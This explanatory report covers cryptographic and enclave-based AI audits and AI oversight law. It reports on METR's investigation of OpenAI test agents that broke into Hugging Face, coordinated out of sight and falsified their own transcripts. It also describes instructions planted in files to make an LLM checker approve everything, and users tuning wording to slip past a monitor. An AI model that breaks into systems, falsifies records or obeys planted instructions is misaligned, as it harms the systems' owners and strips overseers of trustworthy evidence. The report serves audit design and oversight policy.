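3. The developer proves that the committed model passes the test.
4. Later, the developer proves to each user that an answer came from the committed model.

The commitment stops the developer from switching models after step 2, but by then the developer has already seen the test. It can invent training data that makes a model do well on the test and badly elsewhere. In one experiment, a model scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on fresh data of the same kind. A proof of correct training would not help, because the developer did train the model correctly, but on false data. Statistical comparisons of the training data with the audit data did not expose the forgery either.

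Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable to the attack. The papers describing three of those six give too little detail to be sure, but they suggest using public test data, which would make the attack possible.

The remedy is to swap the first two steps, so that the developer commits to the model before the auditor draws fresh test data. A model that is right only 30% of the time would then answer ten new questions correctly with probability

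0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.000006,

or about 1 in 170,000. The auditor also needs new questions for the next audit if the developer learned many of the old ones during this one.

*Attestable Audits* encrypts the test data, which helps only if the data was already secret. All three tests in its prototype are public, so a developer could have trained on them. The claim about invoices is less vulnerable to this attack because it concerns payments the agent has already made. Whether the developer could see the tests before training matters most when a few test cases are used to predict a model's future behaviour.

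### Agentic Witnessing: an AI checker with four possible answers

A fixed test program cannot decide whether a company's code does what its documentation promises. Rowstron puts a language model agent inside the enclave instead, where it reads the auditee's files and answers the requester's questions. An audit goes like this:

1. The auditee hashes every file and signs the list of hashes. If a file changes during the audit, the checker stops.
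2. The auditee starts the checker in an enclave and sets two limits, for example 40 questions from the requester and 50 file requests per question. The chip attests to the checker's published code and to these limits.
3. The requester's own AI agent breaks a broad question into true-or-false ones, and chooses each in light of the answers so far.
4. The checker lists, reads and searches the auditee's files. Both sides add every request and reply to a hash chain.
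5. A filter lets only four answers out: true, false, unsure or error. The checker and the auditee sign each one.
6. The checker writes a full report of its reasoning and encrypts it so that only the auditee can read it. The auditee can produce it later, for instance in court.

Each reply is one of four possible answers, so it carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information, and 40 replies reveal at most 80 bits. That is too little to copy a codebase or a 256-bit key, but enough to reveal a short secret such as a price. Rowstron suggests that the protocol could let the auditee approve each question before the checker answers it.

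Rowstron tested the system on the public code of 21 computer science papers, treating the code as private. Each audit covered five broad questions, used 23 to 54 smaller ones, and took 20 to 85 minutes. When the requester had the right paper, the system classified the code as implementing it in 18 cases, partly implementing it in two and not implementing it in one. When Rowstron substituted a randomly chosen wrong paper, the system in all 21 cases classified the code as not implementing it.

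The other results are less reassuring. Three of the five questions were only about the code, such as whether it seemed complete, so changing the paper should not have affected the answers. Yet 18 of the 63 answers to these questions changed between the two runs. In one case, the checker labelled a codebase complete, while a coding tool with full access found that its source files were empty skeletons. The tool's results matched all of the checker's answers about whether the code matched the paper, but it used the same model and had access to the checker's verdicts, so this agreement is weak evidence.

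The experiment did not test the system's privacy under realistic conditions. The test computer lacked the hardware for an enclave, so Rowstron simulated one. The checker also sent parts of the files to a model outside the enclave, so the model's provider could have read them. A smaller model could run entirely inside the enclave, but would probably make more mistakes.

An auditee can also plant an instruction in its files for the checker to approve everything. The design does not prevent this, but it creates a signed record of the files the checker read. The auditee keeps that record and the key to the full report, so a suspicious requester would need a contract or a court order to see them. Rowstron also suggests asking the checker whether the files contain such an instruction, but a checker that has obeyed the instruction may not report it.

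### Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring: agreeing on the questions first

In the previous design, the requester can choose its questions during the audit. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* proposes setting the questions beforehand. The paper is about AI companies that scan their customers' conversations for dangerous requests. The same software could search for business secrets or political opinions, and customers have no technical way to check whether it does.

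The AI company, which the paper calls the monitor, is the requester here because it wants to know whether conversations contain something harmful. The customer is the auditee. Both sign a plan that states what may be examined. The checker is an openly available language model running in an enclave. The enclave evaluates only questions covered by the plan, and both sides must sign again to change it.

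Suppose the plan allows conversations to be searched only for requests for help with making a biological weapon. An employee of the AI company would need the customer's signature to search the same conversations for news of a merger. The arrangement is meant for customers with a *zero-data-retention* agreement, under which the AI company does not keep their conversations. These customers can verify that safety monitoring stays within the agreed limits, and the AI company still gets the monitoring results.

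A vaguely worded plan could permit a very broad check. A question about "harmful activity", for example, could cover almost anything, so the customer should try the model on sample conversations before signing. But because the model is openly available, a dishonest customer could practise on its own copy until it found wording that escaped detection. The attestation shows that the agreed check ran, but the AI company could still have run another check elsewhere. The company's ordinary servers may also handle the same messages in readable form, so the customer still has to trust those servers or have someone inspect them.

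### Checking events as they happen

Checking the approval rule does not require a language model. Henzinger and colleagues designed two protocols that check exact rules like this one while a system runs. Their "monitor" is the checker in this report. After each event, the checker learns only whether the system has broken the rule.

The rule has to be a circuit with a memory. For invoice 117, let *m* be 1 if a manager has approved the invoice and 0 if not. At each event the circuit computes

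flag = *pay* ∧ ¬*m*,

new *m* = *m* ∨ *appr*.

An approval at 10:40 changes *m* to 1, so the payment at 10:41 leaves the flag at 0. Without the approval, the payment would change the flag to 1.

In the first protocol, both sides know the rule, and the company hides its data with a *garbled circuit*. The circuit consists of gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Take the gate that combines "the agent pays" with "nobody has approved yet":

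1. For each of the gate's two inputs and its output, the company picks two random strings. One secretly means 0 and the other means 1.
2. There are four possible pairs of inputs. For each pair, the company encrypts the correct output string, using the two input strings as the key.
3. It shuffles the four encrypted strings and sends them to the checker, along with the input strings for what really happened.
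4. The checker can decrypt only one of the four. It obtains an output string without knowing what the string means, and uses it to open the next gate.
5. For the final output, the company reveals which string means 0 and which means 1, so the checker can read the flag.

Ordinary garbled circuits work only once. Henzinger and colleagues made them repeatable by taking the strings that encode the memory's new value at the end of one round and using them as inputs to the next. The checker therefore carries the memory forward without being able to read it. After the initial set-up, the company sends only one message per event.

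### When the company does not know the rule

A company that knows the exact rule can look for ways around it. Henzinger and colleagues mention an English hospital trust where financial targets led to the neglect of patients. Their second protocol therefore hides the rule from the system under test.

This is harder because the company must prepare the strings for a circuit without seeing its wiring. The checker rewrites the rule using only one type of gate, so the gate types reveal nothing about it. It assigns a random number *g* to each gate's output, in a number system where working out an exponent is impractically hard. For each gate input connected to that output, it picks a secret exponent *t* and gives the company *g*ᵗ. The company sees all the *g*'s and *g*ᵗ's but cannot tell which *g*ᵗ came from which *g*.

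The company then picks one secret exponent α for 0 and another for 1, and raises every number on both lists to each of them. Because

(*g*ᵅ)ᵗ = (*g*ᵗ)ᵅ,

the checker can convert the string it gets from one gate into the string it needs for the next. The company learns how many gates the circuit has, but not how they connect. It also has to supply all the data that the rule might use, because it does not know which parts matter.

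Hiding the rule slows the check down. On a personal computer, checking one event took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds for small rules, such as a limit on a patient's blood sugar, and about 19 seconds for a rule that counted two types of employee entering and leaving an office building. Nineteen seconds per event is fast enough for a daily check of a bank but too slow for an agent that pays an invoice every few seconds.

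Hiding the rule also removes a protection for the company. A checker could submit a question about the company's prices as its rule, and the protocol would return the answer. The company therefore needs someone it trusts, such as a regulator, to approve the rule on its behalf.

Karimi and colleagues made the check much faster by dividing the checker's work among several computers. The company splits its data into random pieces, as in the addition of 117 and 60, and the computers apply the rule to the pieces. Only the flag is reassembled. In tests with three computers, checking the office rule took 0.07 seconds per event for up to 30 doors and 0.18 seconds for 1,000. The slowest test, with a rule about 1,000 software locks, took 1.27 seconds.

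This speed depends on using separate operators for the computers. In the tested version, any two operators who pooled their pieces could recover the data, so the three should not belong to the same firm. All three also know the rule, and any of them could reveal it to the company.

### Where the trust moves

Each design removes the need to trust the auditee's word about the result, but the requester and the auditee then have to trust something else. With zero-knowledge proofs, they may have to trust the set-up, among other things. Some proof systems start from secret random numbers that somebody must destroy afterwards, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs. *Show Me You Comply* recommends systems with a transparent set-up, which has no such secret.

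| Design | Chip maker | Proof set-up | Host and other operators | Code reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Attestable Audits* | Must protect the secrets and the score | None | Host can only stop the audit, unless it breaks the chip's protection | Must check the enclave's software, and the regulator must check the secret tests |
| Agentic Witnessing | Must protect the files and the answers | None | An outside model provider can read what it receives | Must check the checker's code, but cannot guarantee its model's judgement |
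| Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring | Must protect the conversations and the results | None | The AI company must not run other checks elsewhere | Must check the plan, the code and the model |
| Zero-knowledge proof | None | Must leave no secret that could forge proofs | None | Must check that the circuit matches the claim |
| Runtime verification, two parties | None | None | Both sides must follow the protocol | Must check the rule, which the company cannot do if it is hidden |
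| Runtime verification, several computers | None | None | Operators must follow the protocol and not pool their data | Must check the rule on the company's behalf |

None of these designs ensures that the input is true or complete. Both runtime protocols assume that the company enters its real data, so a company that entered a false approval for invoice 117 would get a clean result. A zero-knowledge proof about a log with a missing payment would also be valid. The best remedy is for the payments firm to sign the log and for the enclave or circuit to verify that signature during the check. The company then cannot substitute a different log, but the customer still needs the bank statement to check that the log includes every payment.

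### Costs and suitable claims

The published costs come from different tasks and machines, so they give only a rough idea of what each method would cost in an audit:

| Method | Claims it suits | Cost in published tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests in an enclave | "This model scored 90% on these questions" | About twice the price of the same ordinary processor, and 48 times that of a graphics processor |
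| AI checker in an enclave | "This code does what the paper describes" | 20 to 85 minutes for five broad questions, without a real enclave |
| Runtime verification, two parties, hidden rule | "No payment came before its approval" | 0.2 to 20 seconds per event |
| Runtime verification, several computers | The same | 0.06 to 1.3 seconds per event |

Zero-knowledge proofs work well for exact claims about data that the auditee has already committed to, such as a claim that a month's log satisfies the approval rule. For large language models, *Attestable Audits* describes them as orders of magnitude slower than enclaves. *Show Me You Comply* lists some compromises that need less computation. One system proves only a random sample of a model's answers and commits to the rest with a hash chain. Another divides the model's work among computers that must not collude, and hides test inputs among the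 real ones to catch substitutions, much as a customer plants violations. Both systems have a good chance of detecting cheating, but neither gives certainty about every answer.

Of these methods, only the AI checker can apply a vague policy such as "treat suppliers fairly", because the others need an exact rule. Its attestation would show which program gave the verdict but not whether the verdict was reasonable, and the requester could not read the checker's reasoning. A human auditor under a confidentiality agreement may be better for such a claim.

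The circuit or enclave program should also be able to return "undecidable", even though this reveals slightly more about the log. Otherwise, if the company failed to produce a proof of compliance, the customer could not tell a violation from a lost record.

For the March invoices, the customer's simplest option is to run a short matching program in an enclave. The payments firm signs the log, the bank signs the statement, and both encrypt their files for the enclave. The customer and the company agree on the program beforehand, and the customer receives only the verdict and the attestation. If they cannot agree on a chip maker to trust, they can use a zero-knowledge proof instead, but somebody will have to turn the program into a circuit first.

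## Who holds each job in current laws and audits

Under most current laws and audits, the auditee keeps the record. They differ more in who checks it and in what the checker may publish. The table covers the main EU and US arrangements and one completed investigation, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, investigated a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

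| Arrangement | Who requests | Who records | Who checks | Who pays | Who can re-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk system, internal control | The law | Developer and business users | Developer | Developer | National authority |
| EU AI Act, high-risk system, outside assessor | The law | Developer and business users | Assessor that the developer picks | Developer | National authority |
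| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | European Commission | Developer | Commission or experts it appoints | Commission | EU Court of Justice, for fines |
| Certificate under ISO/IEC 42006 | Company that wants it | The same company | Certification body | The same company | Accreditation body |
| Illinois SB 315 | The law | Developer | Auditor that the developer hires | Developer | Next year's auditor |
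| California AB 1405 | Whoever orders the audit | Auditee | Registered auditor | Usually the auditee | State agency, after a complaint |
| White House accord | Each company | The same company | Outside auditor or evaluator | Not specified | Committee of the company's board |
| METR's investigation | OpenAI and METR, by agreement | OpenAI | METR | No fee, but OpenAI gave free use of its models | Only people OpenAI admits |
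| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic or OpenAI | The same company | METR and others | No common rule | Other evaluators the company admits |

On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, only the Commission's evaluations could earn the top grade for control of the auditor. In every other row, the auditee either does the first check itself or picks, hires or admits the party that does it.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its strictest duties for *high-risk* systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The Act calls the company that develops such a system the *provider* and a business that uses it the *deployer*. The system must log events automatically, and each company must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The deployer must also watch how the system performs and tell the provider about any risks it notices. If an applicant complains after seven months, the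 employer may already have deleted the log, unless another law requires longer storage.

The compliance check happens before the provider puts the system on the market. For ranking software, the provider does this check itself, so it is both the auditee and the checker. Under this procedure, called *internal control*, the provider compares its documentation and quality management with the Act's requirements and then declares that the system conforms.

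Biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need an outside assessor called a *notified body*, which a national authority has approved. The provider can choose internal control instead if it has fully applied the official technical standards. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the existing checks for those products, which often involve a notified body.

A notified body can examine the training and test data, and can run its own tests if the provider's are unconvincing. But the provider normally chooses and pays the body, as the plants in Gujarat did with their auditors. For biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the Act instead puts a public authority in the notified body's place.

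Neither procedure can use logs from real customers, because none exist yet. When a national authority investigates later, it can demand documents and logs and, under stricter conditions, the source code. That makes the authority the real second checker, but it depends on logs kept by the companies it is investigating.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The purchasing agent that paid invoice 117 would probably not count as high-risk even then, because the list covers decisions about people, such as hiring, schooling and personal credit. Its customer would still need a contract to get an audit.

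Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and underlie most chatbots. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can request documents from a provider and, if these are not enough, either evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through a software interface or to its source code, and can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

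Here the requester and the checker are both independent of the auditee, but the Act does not require regular evaluations. The Commission can start one when documents leave doubts or when it suspects a serious risk, so a model may go for years without an outside check under these powers.

### ISO/IEC 42006 and the certifiers

Companies can also seek a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the certification bodies that award the certificate, including what their auditors must know about AI. An accreditation body assesses the certification bodies and may watch them carry out an audit.

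This means the checkers are themselves re-checked regularly, which doesn't happen in most of the other arrangements. But the company chooses and pays its certifier, and the certificate covers the company's procedures. A purchasing company's agent could pay three invoices without approval in a month when the company had a valid certificate and a sound procedure for reviewing the agent's mistakes.

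### Illinois: a yearly audit of the developer's own framework

Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers when it enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in 2026. According to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the yearly audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The developer hires the auditor, who must have technical expertise in the safety of advanced models.

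McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, explains that the auditor and the company it audits may have no financial interest in each other apart from the fee, and that the fee cannot depend on the result. The law therefore prohibits a bonus for a clean report, but an auditor may still fear losing next year's contract.

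The law requires the developer to give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published with redactions, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out. The public gets much less information. The developer must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

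Law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. Skadden writes that it covers the Act's obligations, and Crowell & Moring writes that it examines the risks of models and the measures against them. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the statute, which calls for an audit of compliance with one section, on *frontier AI frameworks*. In a framework, a developer explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. LegiScan's bill summary, *IL SB0315* (2026), lists the topics a framework must address, such as cybersecurity, internal governance and the company's own use of its models.

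The developer therefore writes much of the policy for its own audit. Suppose one company promises in its framework to test whether each new model can help someone make biological weapons, and another promises to do so "where appropriate". The first company breaks its promise if it skips a test, but the second can argue that the test was not appropriate. The second company's auditor can recommend a stricter framework but may have no violation to report.

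### California: a register of auditors

California's AB 1405 regulates AI auditors but does not require developers to hire one. CIO Dive reported that the governor signed it together with SB 813, which sets out how outside organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law. The enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires a state agency to open a public register of auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may offer or carry out audits of the controls a company needs in order to comply with California AI law.

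To register, an auditor pays a fee and submits details of its services, certifications and methods. The register must carry a notice that the state does not endorse the auditors listed. A customer could use the register to find out which standards an auditor claims to apply, but not how accurate its past audits were.

The rules on independence are more demanding:

- An auditor must refuse the job if it has an interest that would be expected to impair its judgement, although a reasonable fee does not count as one.
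- It may not audit systems or controls that it helped to design or run.
- Its staff may not seek or accept a job with the auditee during the audit.
- It may not assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the auditee with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

Earlier drafts also barred an auditor from working for the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law dropped this, so an auditor can write a lenient report and then immediately apply for a job at the company. The law still bars auditors who worked for the company in the 12 months before the audit, which limits Brundage and colleagues' suggestion that recent employees of AI companies could help as subcontractors.

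AB 1405 deals well with missing evidence. The auditor must state in its report anything within the scope that it did not assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access it had. It must keep the report and its supporting documents for at least ten years. If someone reports misconduct, the agency can obtain the information it needs to investigate and remove the auditor from the register. But under the law, the report goes only to the auditee, and no one has to publish it.

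Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules on independence and reporting instead. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, the state's accountancy board investigates.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page. Each company promises four layers of control:

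1. Technical controls monitor its models during training and use.
2. An internal team makes sure that those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, though the companies agreed to meet and develop standards. Until those standards exist, one company could let an evaluator study its training records for a year, another could buy a two-week review of its paperwork, and both could claim to have kept the promise. The accord also says it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

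### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

METR tried to answer open questions about what the agents had done and why, rather than audit OpenAI against a rule, but its work involved the same three jobs.

OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions on 29 July. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI also chose the period, 26 June to 13 July. The agreement left out earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the quality of its safeguards and its plans for repair. The Decoder reported that METR had called for full investigations to trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and to assess the developer's remedies, but this investigation covered neither.

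Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free. OpenAI supplied the two main records: messages the agents had left for one another, and transcripts of each agent's actions and reasoning. METR also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

The first transcripts METR received were a selection. To test their coverage, METR drew messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Most of these agents were missing, so OpenAI invited the team back and supplied more transcripts.

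| Visit | Transcripts | Share of the relevant activity they contained |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, then about 200 more | Not yet measured |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Roughly 30% |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A little over 90% |

The additional transcripts changed the findings. METR learned only on the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, so a report based on the first selection would have left this out.

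In the final test, METR traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that wrote them, and six more to an agent whose transcript it had. It concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the messages. That is a fair best estimate, but the sample alone gives slightly less assurance. If a share *u* of all messages came from agents outside the set, the chance of finding at most one such message among 100 would be

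(1 − *u*)¹⁰⁰ + 100*u*(1 − *u*)⁹⁹,

which falls to 5% when *u* is about 4.7%. The sample therefore gives 95% confidence that the set covers at least 95.3% of the messages, assuming that METR traced them correctly.

The test would also miss an agent that never used the main message board. OpenAI had found most of the transcripts by searching for agents that used the board, so this agent would appear in neither record. METR found signs of communication elsewhere, but judged that it was a small share of the total.

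### What METR could not inspect

METR could not search OpenAI's systems itself and had to ask for each dataset. It could not question the model behind about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. METR relied solely on OpenAI's assurance that nobody had removed anything from the transcripts, although it saw no sign of removals. It saw only one transcript from before 7 July. OpenAI had wiped an earlier message board on 6 July, and told METR that no critical step was missing.

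The agents may also have altered the evidence. More than 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. The cases METR found were all small experiments and easy to spot, but its search missed some cases it already knew about. OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July, after agents had gained the access needed to edit them. METR thought significant changes were unlikely but could not rule them out. Hugging Face's own account matched the transcripts on at least one fact, the time when the agents lost access to its systems.

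The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR gave most of the analysis to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5% of the agents under investigation ran on the same model, so the checker shared a component with the auditee. METR reported that its analysis agents made several errors, including overlooking a large amount of data when preparing a chart and inventing differences between two datasets.

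In one case, an analysis agent described a plainly deceptive action without making clear that it was deceptive. A second analysis agent, which METR asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents had approved the action. METR found no evidence that its analysis agents had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed if they had.

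OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, whereas METR's private version had more than 100. According to a statement on the cover, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the removals marked in the text. METR did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and did not confirm the claims in it.

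METR also admitted that it wanted good relations with AI companies so that they would not be discouraged from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions. It stands by its conclusions. A checker that charges no fee can still depend on the auditee for access, as Brundage and colleagues had warned.

These limits affect some findings more than others. The evidence that hundreds of agents cooperated is strong, because two large records agree and METR measured their coverage. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is much weaker, because it depends on a search by a model that tended to describe the agents' conduct too favorably, and a few well-hidden cases would overturn it.

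### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

METR had to negotiate for each new set of transcripts. An *embedded evaluator* works inside the company for a longer period, with access close to an employee's. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit such evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, six people received company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

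UA.News describes three tiers of evaluator. Organisations in the bottom tier, such as SecureBio, which works on biological risks, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier.

Anthropic has given up the right to block METR's reports, but it can have some kinds of information removed, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how its models are built. UA.News reports that the company may request these removals, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require them. METR may tell readers what kind of information is missing and whether it agrees with the removal. These terms are better than OpenAI's in August, which let OpenAI remove any non-public information except a general account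 of the engagement.

OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Altman pledged. OpenAI presents the agreements as the first phase of its programme and as fulfilling the White House accord, whose terms are much less demanding than what Altman asked for. The assessors may not have started work yet.

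Access to staff may be as important as access to files, because an employee can tell an evaluator which files to ask for. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reposted CNBC article, reported in October that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, an evaluator's work would be harder, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

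The article also notes that nobody has settled how to fund evaluators or whom they should report to. There are few evaluators, and METR now works with both companies. If METR overlooks a kind of fault at one company, it may well overlook the same kind at the other.

### The AI Assurance Levels

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels rise as the auditor gets more access, works for longer and relies less on the company's own statements. AAL-1 covers audits of particular systems over a limited time. AAL-4 means continuous verification that would remain reliable even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. The paper treats AAL-1 as a starting point for developers of advanced models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. The upper two levels need methods that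 are not ready yet.

Nobody has published official ratings of these arrangements, so the comparisons here are rough. METR's August investigation comes closest to AAL-1. It lasted six days, covered one incident and relied on OpenAI's statements for several important facts, although METR had access to raw transcripts and interviews, which is more than many short audits get. Anthropic's arrangement could support AAL-2 or higher if METR uses its access to check the company's statements against internal records. It cannot reach AAL-4 while METR depends on systems that Anthropic controls.

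Neither the Illinois law nor the White House accord sets a level. Two Illinois developers could receive equally favourable summaries from audits of very different depth, and readers could tell the audits apart if the level were stated.

### Why developers keep the records, and how auditors reply

Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything that bears on safety because some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Its agreement with METR also protects customers' data and legal advice. OpenAI cited intellectual property as the reason for many of its redactions. In early August, it also decided not to assemble the full set of records METR had proposed, because that would have taken much longer.

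These are good reasons not to publish the records, but weaker reasons to withhold them from an auditor who works in the company's offices on its equipment. METR examined over a thousand transcripts that way without publishing them. OpenAI's concern about delay was reasonable, and METR offered to publish with a clear warning about the gaps. OpenAI still delivered most of the data within two weeks, and METR thought the data made the report much stronger.

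Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that auditors need to see more than the finished model. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is still using a model internally, and many depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use. A test shortly before release would not reveal either. Apollo stands to benefit if this conclusion is accepted, since it has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the July incident supports it. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a pre-release test would not have included it.

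Giving one evaluator access does not let others repeat its work. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, wants repeatable tests and expert evaluators as well as access. Hugging Face has been discussing an evaluator role with Anthropic, and repeatable tests would help it if it had to confirm METR's results.

A developer could keep its own records and still make them easier to trust by sending hourly hashes of them to an outsider, as in the schemes for payment logs and AI data centres. If OpenAI had done this in July, METR could have checked whether anyone had changed the stored messages before OpenAI copied them on 20 July. METR would still have needed a second record that the agents couldn't reach to detect any entries they had falsified before the system logged them.
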